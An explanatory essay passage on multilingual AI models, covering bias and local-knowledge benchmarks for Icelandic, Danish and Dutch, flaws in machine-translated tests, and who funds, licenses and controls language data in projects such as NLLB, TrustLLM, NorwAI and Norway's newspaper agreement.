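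Prejudice against a minority is a different problem from bias toward one country over another. A model could treat Danish Muslims and Danish Christians alike and still answer Danish users as if American law applied to them. Another could answer questions about Danish law accurately and still repeat insults about immigrants. Testing with a dataset about minorities would reveal the second fault but not the first.

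*Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) shows what such a dataset can look like, although it is not clear whether TrustLLM had any part in it. It adapts an American test into 1,463 pairs of Dutch sentences covering nine kinds of bias. In each pair, one sentence is about a disadvantaged group and the other is about an advantaged one.

The American original was also one of two tests used in *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (Nie, Fromm and colleagues, 2024), a study that TrustLLM partly funded. The researchers trained five models on one language each (English, German, French, Italian or Spanish) and a sixth on equal parts of all five. Each had roughly 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 52 billion tokens.

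The first test, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,508 pairs. One contrasts "John ran into his old football friend" with the same sentence about a woman called Shaniqua. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable, minus 50, so an even-handed model scores 0. The second test, BBQ, describes a scene and asks a question about the people in it. In some scenes the text does not reveal the answer, and the correct reply is that it is unclear. For these scenes,

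bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name someone − 1)

Suppose a model names someone in 80 of 100 unclear scenes, and 48 of those answers fit the stereotype. Its accuracy is 20%, and its bias score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If it becomes more cautious and names someone in only 40 scenes, with 24 of those answers fitting the stereotype, its bias score falls to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The score has halved, although 60% of the answers that name someone still fit the stereotype.

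The multilingual model scored closer to 0 than the single-language models on CrowS-Pairs in all five languages. It was also more accurate overall on BBQ. It did much better on unclear scenes and somewhat worse on clear ones, apparently because it more often replied that the answer was unknown. Nie and colleagues conclude that multilingual training reduces bias.

The multilingual model may have appeared less biased because it understood the languages less well. It had seen only a fifth as much text in each language as the single-language models. On a reading test with four options, it scored 27% to 30%, compared with 32% to 35% for the single-language models and 25% for guessing. A model that understood nothing would pick the stereotyped sentence half the time and so get a perfect score of 0 on CrowS-Pairs. Accuracy on BBQ may also have been close to guessing. Nie and colleagues report that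 their models scored 20.83% below GPT-3's accuracy of 55.73%. If they mean percentage points, the models were right about 35% of the time, and guessing among three answers gives 33%. Repeating the experiment with larger models that understand every language well would show whether the reduction in bias is real.

The tests also measure mostly American prejudices. Nie and colleagues translated them with DeepL and had fluent speakers check 58 sentences per language. On average, the speakers judged 50 of these correct and found that 48 kept the same bias. But an accurate German translation of a test sentence about someone named Shaniqua does not show how a model treats someone with a Turkish name. Stereotypes about age or disability probably carry over better. The researchers warn that the biases in the tests may be specific to English-speaking regions.

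Later work gives little reason to expect that adding languages reliably reduces stereotypes. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews tests in many languages and finds no single pattern. It also reports that models that appear unbiased when questioned directly can still contain biased associations. Nie and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Levy and colleagues, in which older multilingual models favoured whichever groups were dominant in each language's culture. If newer models do the same, training on more local text could reduce bias between countries while adding the local majority's prejudices against minorities.

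Researchers can study such local prejudices in Icelandic blog comments. CORDIS lists two project papers in which Friðriksdóttir and colleagues labelled comments for qualities such as toxicity, hate speech, sarcasm and sympathy. Icelanders wrote these comments for each other, so they can contain insults that a list translated from American English would miss. But EuroEval, the project's testing platform, uses the comments to test whether a model can recognise positive and negative feelings, so a good score does not show that the model avoids prejudice in its own writing.

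### Testing knowledge of Iceland

TrustLLM's clearest work on local knowledge is a set of 2,000 questions about Icelandic history and culture. For *WikiQA-IS*, Arnardóttir, Einarsson and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to write questions and answers from Icelandic Wikipedia articles and news stories. TrustLLM funded one of the five authors.

GPT-4 Turbo also rated each question and its source article from 0 to 1 for quality and for relevance to Iceland. The researchers kept only questions where both ratings were at least 0.7. This left 29% of the questions from Wikipedia. A spelling and grammar program corrected 26% of the questions and 42% of the answers. One native speaker then reviewed 2,390 pairs, discarded 390 and corrected most of the rest.

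Thirty models answered the questions without options to choose from. GPT-4o compared each reply with the correct answer and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 point. Its marks agreed well with those of human markers, scoring 0.75 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.7 |
| o1-preview | 44.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.0 |
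| Llama 3.1 405B | 33.8 |

For 761 of the questions, or 38%, no model gave an excellent answer. Almost half of the hardest questions were about people, compared with about a third of all the questions. These models date from 2024, so current ones may perform considerably better.

The test covers only what appears in Wikipedia and the news, and Arnardóttir and colleagues note that it leaves out oral traditions and much of contemporary culture. It also measures a model's knowledge without adding to it. The project's own 7.8-billion-parameter model has no public score on the test, so people outside the project can't tell whether training on Germanic text taught the model more about Iceland. TrustLLM also built Svarkur, a tool that answers questions in Icelandic, and worked on having models look up facts in documents. Looking up facts could help with local knowledge that a model never learned,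 if someone has written it down.

Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for Denmark using *Daisy*, a test from the University of Southern Denmark, which was not a TrustLLM partner. They asked five open models about works in Denmark's official cultural canon. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.27 out of 1 for overlap between its answers and the correct ones, although the facts are on Wikipedia. Differences in wording may explain some of the lost marks.

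### Translated tests and instructions

Some tests on EuroEval show the problems that can arise when developers translate tests instead of writing them locally. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues had three specialists in Icelandic check samples from twelve Icelandic tests. In EuroEval's machine-translated version of an American school science test, the specialists judged only 20% of the questions valid and 37% severely flawed. One question consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. They found no valid questions in a machine-translated test of common sense. They found no severe flaws in the sample from a test that people had translated and adapted to Iceland.

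EuroEval leaves these two machine-translated tests out of its published rankings, so the errors do not distort them. Better translation would still leave some cultural bias, since one of the science questions is about why Nevada gets so little rain. Careless adaptation also creates errors. In Miðeind's version of the same test, the translation model replaced people's names with Icelandic ones, turning Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson" in a question about bacteria in milk.

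TrustLLM's instruction data raises the same issue. According to Heintz (2024), the English prompts that speakers rewrote on the project's website came from Open Assistant, a public collection. At first, only project members took part. The share of the finished data that began in English does not appear to be public.

The method of creating prompts matters as well as the share. If an English prompt asks what to cook for Thanksgiving, a literal translation teaches an Icelandic assistant about an American holiday. A rewritten prompt might ask about Christmas dinner in Reykjavík, which is more useful, but the subject still comes from the English collection. Someone writing a prompt from scratch might ask about the autumn sheep round-up instead. *Value Drifts* found that training on example answers largely sets the values a model expresses, so even 1,000 prompts per language could have a noticeable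 effect.

Both projects did much more for language than for culture. NLLB was never likely to supply local knowledge or change values, because a translation system should keep to the meaning of its source text. TrustLLM could have done both, but its published evidence consists mainly of tests and small experiments.

| Aim | NLLB | TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Language ability | Large measured gains in translation, though output in the smallest languages is often poor | Better small models for Icelandic and Faroese; main model not available for outside tests |
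| Local knowledge | Passes on what the source contains and adds nothing | A good test of Icelandic knowledge, but no public score for the project's own model |
| Values | Keeps the source's values by design | European values as a stated aim, but no published comparison with Europeans' opinions |
| Stereotypes | Catches some added insults, but not prejudice in polite language | Danish and Dutch datasets with no results in the progress report; one inconclusive experiment using American tests |

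## Who pays, who chooses the languages and who controls the data

Meta paid for No Language Left Behind and chose its 200 languages. The European Union paid for TrustLLM, whose partners chose Germanic languages. In other projects, speakers of a language have organised the work themselves. The source of funding affects which languages get a model and often who may use it.

### A company's own project

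A company can include languages that no government would pay for. NLLB-200 covers Dinka, Tamasheq and Lombard, and one public funder would be unlikely to support all three. But a company can also change its plans. Meta could reverse its decision to focus on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It announced that decision in August 2026, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026).

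Work that a company has already published can survive such changes. The NLLB Team (2022) now directs users of FLORES and NLLB-Seed to newer versions maintained by a separate group, the Open Language Data Initiative.

The translation model has stricter terms. According to Meta's *nllb-200-3.3B* page, its licence is CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets anyone use, change and share the model non-commercially if they give credit. A start-up in Dakar may not sell a version adapted to local Wolof, though a university there may make one and give it away. Meta also describes NLLB-200 as a research model that it did not release for production use. These terms probably hold back small companies more than large ones, because Google has its own translation models, while a Senegalese firm may have little else to start from.

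Meta has since used looser licence terms for speech recognition. It published its Omnilingual speech models under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, along with recordings in 348 under-served languages that companies may also use. The European Open Source AI Index's *Omnilingual ASR* entry notes that these recordings are only a small fraction of the training data. Companies can therefore build on the finished models, but nobody outside Meta can reproduce them or check most of the training data.

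### Governments and official languages

Public funders tend to support the languages of their own citizens. The EU helped to fund *EuroLLM-22B*, which includes Maltese because it is an official EU language, even though it has only about half a million speakers. Basque has more speakers but is not among the model's 35 languages.

Germany's Soofi S covers only German and English. KI-Bundesverband (2025), the German AI association that coordinates the project, reported 20 million euros in funding from the economics ministry up to the end of July 2026. That is nearly three times TrustLLM's budget, and German is already in the best-resourced class of languages. According to a Soofi press release, the ministry's money comes from the EU's NextGenerationEU recovery programme.

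Soofi's developers call even native German text "scarce" in their description of the base model, and say they added machine-translated and synthetic German made from English sources. They also licensed 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade publications. Few other languages have that much journalism to license or a ministry to pay for it.

NorwAI, Norway's national research centre for AI, is part of NTNU, which was also a TrustLLM partner. In *NorwAI's Large Language Models*, Gulla, Liu and Zhang (2026) describe models for Norwegian and other Scandinavian languages. Between 2023 and 2025, they raised the share of Nynorsk in the Norwegian part of their training text from 1.1% to 5.2%, and the share of Sámi from nothing to 0.155%. The whole collection has 88 billion tokens, so this national project includes Sámi but has very little text in it, at most about 137 million tokens.

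Apertus is an exception to this pattern, since it covers over 1,000 languages with Swiss public support. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built it, with the telecoms company Swisscom as a partner. The Swiss AI Initiative promises public data, code, weights and methods on its page *Open weights, open data, open science*. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the model was downloaded more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks make it less competitive.

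The umbrella organisation for Romansh, a small national language of Switzerland, believes its translation system contributed to a marked improvement in Apertus's Romansh, according to *Lia Rumantscha* (2026), an article on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com.

TildeOpen combines private and public resources. The Latvian company Tilde chose the languages and trained the model with computing time it had won in an EU competition.

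Public funding usually has an end date, and the funder may not pay anyone to finish or maintain the work after that. TrustLLM's funding ended with its main model still unpublished. But people can take their skills to other projects, and Michael Fromm, who co-wrote two of the TrustLLM-funded studies described earlier, is now one of Soofi's technical leaders.

### Projects that speakers run

Masakhane is a network of African researchers who build datasets and models for African languages. Its members choose languages they know and publish much of their work for anyone to use.

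Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, keeps more control over the data it collects. It gathered recordings from Māori speakers and used them to build speech recognition. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, the organisation looks after the data on behalf of the community instead of owning it. Outsiders must ask permission to use the data, and their use should benefit Māori.

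Projects led by a language's own speakers often struggle for money. Surangika Ranathunga, who led the audit of NLLB's Sinhala and Tamil pairs, told Massey University's *AI speaks English* that funding is short in many regions, so researchers have to collaborate across countries. Her team has spent three years on a set of more than 100,000 parallel sentences in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and has relied on a grant from Google to do it.

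In *Africa's AI challenge*, Barker (2026) reports that Togo has asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for AI models in local languages. Whether they keep any say over this material depends on the terms on which they contribute.

| | Company (Meta) | Public projects | Speakers' projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | Governments and the EU, sometimes with companies | Volunteers, foundations and company grants |
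| Who chooses the languages | Its researchers | Funders and partners, who often choose official languages | Members or the community |
| What they release | Models and some data, on terms that vary | Everything in the case of Apertus; tools and small models in the case of TrustLLM | Often open data at Masakhane; access by permission at Te Hiku Media |
| Who can stop the work | The company | The funder, usually by not renewing a grant | Donors by withdrawing money, and the community by refusing permission |

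### Who may use the models

Models described as "open" have very different terms of use. Gulla and colleagues call NorwAI's models "openly available", but only to organisations, companies and students in the Nordic countries. The licence on NorwAI's page for its 24-billion-parameter model limits use to organisations based in Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland or Iceland, unless NTNU consents otherwise. These organisations may use the model for their own purposes but may not resell it. They must also apply for access, which can take a day or two.

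The licence does not mention the Faroe Islands, which belong to the Kingdom of Denmark but govern most of their own affairs. A Faroese organisation would be wise to ask before using the model.

| Model | Who may use it | Commercial use | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | Anyone | No | Give credit |
| Meta's Omnilingual speech models | Anyone | Yes | Keep the licence and copyright notices |
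| NorwAI's 24-billion-parameter model | Nordic organisations and students | For the user's own purposes, with no resale | No uses that harm health, safety or basic rights |
| National Library of Norway's models | Anyone | Yes | No deliberate copying of training text and no services that replace the licensed newspapers |
| Soofi S (beta) | Selected partners | Not yet settled | Open release promised under a permissive licence |

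NorwAI argues that Norway needs control over its own language models, built on Norwegian data and values. The Nordic limit may also have reassured the media companies that supplied about 6.5% of the text. But it does little to stop foreign competition, because OpenAI and Google don't need a Norwegian university's model to serve Norwegian users. It mainly affects people such as researchers in Estonia who want to test the model, or Norwegian-language publishers based abroad. Participants in *Norallm vs Norwai*, a Hugging Face discussion, contrast NorwAI's models with another Norwegian family that has an Apache 2.0 licence and no such limit.

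### The argument over open data

The practical case for open data is strongest for small languages, where few people have the resources to repeat work. The Faroese translation system that beat most LLMs started from NLLB, which was available to download and adapt. Ranathunga makes the same argument about Sri Lanka, where the government is considering its own translation systems and could build on her team's data and models instead of starting from scratch.

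Open data also lets outsiders find mistakes. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S* (2026) reports that people outside the project found rephrased questions from a science test, GPQA, in Soofi's published training data. The developers had meant to include only practice questions, but GPQA's test questions are labelled "train" on Hugging Face, and the developers' software relied on that label. Soofi's score on the affected tasks had risen from 32.3 to 43.4 during training, which looked like normal progress. The consortium dropped GPQA from its results and recalculated the scores of all 16 models it had compared. Outsiders probably could not have found the error in a closed model.

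One argument for community control is that a recording is hard to remove from a model that has been trained on it. When a community publishes its data, the companies with the most computing power are likely to gain the most. They can charge the community for a service in its own language, and they have no duty to share the income or fix the model's mistakes in that language. Some recordings also contain prayers, family histories or other material that people shared for one purpose and would not want a company to use for another.

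E.M. Lewis-Jong, who heads the Mozilla Data Collective, told the Associated Press that the "original sin" of many AI tools was their use of text scraped from the internet (ABC News, *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI*, 2026). Her organisation runs a platform where communities can share language data on their own terms.

Many people share both concerns. Ranathunga advocates open research but objects to Sri Lankan data going to overseas systems that Sri Lankans do not control.

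Controlling data has drawbacks too. If a community withholds its best recordings and texts, developers may still train on whatever they can find, such as Bible translations and poor machine translations. People who still use the large models in that language would then get worse results. A licence also binds only developers who respect it, so a strict one can shut out a local start-up while a less careful company scrapes similar material from the web.

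The better choice seems to depend on the material. Test sets and translations of encyclopedia articles are most useful when everyone can use and correct them. But a mistake in sharing recordings of elders is hard to undo, so the speakers should first decide whether to share them, even if that delays a better model.

### Norway's agreement with its newspapers

Norway has tried to make its language models open without releasing the text used to train them. The *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material in the training of Norwegian language models* (2026) from Kopinor, which collects copyright fees for writers, journalists and publishers, lets the National Library of Norway train models on newspaper text. The rights holders receive 45 million kroner for 2026, about 4 million euros, which is more than half of TrustLLM's entire budget. After that, the payment rises with consumer prices.

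The agreement works as follows:

1. Newspapers supply their text to the library, which chooses what to use and may not pass the collection on to third parties.
2. The library trains general models and shares them free of charge. It may not use the text to train specialised models that deliver news services.
3. A rights holder can withdraw its works at any time, but only from future training. Every three months, the library also removes individual articles that rights holders have listed, for example because of defamation or privacy.
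4. The library watches for misuse of its models. It has to warn offenders and end their licence if they do not stop.
5. Either side can end the agreement from 2028, with notice by the end of September the year before. Models that the library has already released stay available.

The National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026) allows anyone in the world to use, adapt and sell the library's models. Users may not deliberately recreate the training text or run a service whose main purpose is to replace the licensed newspapers, for example by summarising their articles. These limits also apply to new models trained on the output of the library's models. The library's *FAQ on the model license* (2026) says the limits are meant to stop uses that compete directly with the rights holders' business.

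Publishers in the agreement are exempt from the rule on replacement services, but they lose the exemption if they withdraw their works, which gives them a reason to stay. The library treats a representative collection as a condition of the agreement, so it can ask for new terms or end the agreement if so many publishers leave that the collection no longer represents Norwegian text.

This is a good compromise for Norwegian, because local developers get a free model and the newspapers get paid. But the payments go to those who hold rights in published text, not to speakers in general. If the Norwegian authorities approve Kopinor for the purpose, the library may also use works by people Kopinor does not represent, without their consent, unless they opt out.

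The library may build on another developer's model, and the agreement does not cover that model's original training data either. A Norwegian model could therefore combine licensed newspapers with text that someone else scraped without permission.

Few small language communities could copy this arrangement. It needs newspapers, an organisation that can bargain for them, a national library with the skills to train models and a state willing to pay every year. Te Hiku Media's approach would probably suit a community with mainly oral traditions better.

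### The commitment of September 2026

The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists the 60 organisations that announced a joint five-year goal on 21 September 2026. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank and Masakhane, but not Meta or the leading Chinese developers.

The goal is that an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in current models will be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice". In the joint statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the signatories call for four things that bear on control of the data:

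- **Consent:** developers should gather data responsibly and with consent, and protect privacy and data sovereignty.
- **Open data:** every developer should be able to use non-proprietary data under open licences.
- **Benchmarks:** partners should set tests that measure real gains, and ensure that developers use them.
- **Return to communities:** value should flow back through local ownership, training and support for local research.

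None of this appears to be binding. The statement lists intentions but no sums of money, duties for particular signatories or penalties. The partners still have to work out the coalition's governance over the coming year. Mark Suzman, who leads the Gates Foundation, told the Associated Press that a secretariat will track what each signatory commits to. If the secretariat publishes the results, that could put some pressure on companies.

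The wording also allows weak compliance. Companies can keep their data closed by treating it as proprietary. The statement does not specify whether consent must come from each speaker or from the community, or what should happen to text that developers have already scraped. It also sets no minimum quality, so a tool that answers badly in Hausa might count towards the goal.

A target based on number of people will probably favour the larger languages. The coalition does not explain the 3.4 billion figure in its statement, but it happens to equal the combined speakers of classes 0 to 3 in Joshi and colleagues' ranking. If the coalition meant those classes, it could reach 1.4 billion people with just the 47 languages in classes 2 and 3. The 2,191 languages in class 0 average fewer than 500,000 speakers each, so a coalition that wants to show quick progress has good reason to leave them until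 last.

The signatories also say that the barrier "is no longer the technology". That may be true of languages with tens of millions of speakers and a fair amount of text, but it seems too optimistic for Kanuri or Tzotzil, which even Meta's 2026 translation model could barely write.

The commitment could still do a lot of good. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic acknowledged to the Associated Press that the company's products lag in many African languages, and a public benchmark would show whether that changes. Google is already paying to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district of India. The coalition may be most useful if it persuades companies to pay for such work and communities to set the terms.

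### What European rules ask for

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for that summary includes a description of the languages in the data. But neither the Act nor its code of practice for these models appears to require separate performance or safety results for each language. A developer could therefore disclose that it trained a model on Maltese without revealing whether the model refuses dangerous requests in Maltese as reliably as in English.

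It would help if developers that advertise support for a language published at least one quality score and one safety score for that language, using tests that its speakers have checked. This would cost the large companies little, but someone would first have to pay for good tests in the smaller languages.

The Alliance for Language Technologies (ALT-EDIC), a consortium of EU member states, could organise some of this work. The Commission set it up in February 2024, with its seat in Villers-Cotterêts in northern France. It aims to pool scarce language data and help European developers build and adapt models. Shared data could remain available after a three-year grant like TrustLLM's ends, because the member states can keep the consortium running. But its members are governments, so speakers of a language without official status depend on their government to argue for that language.
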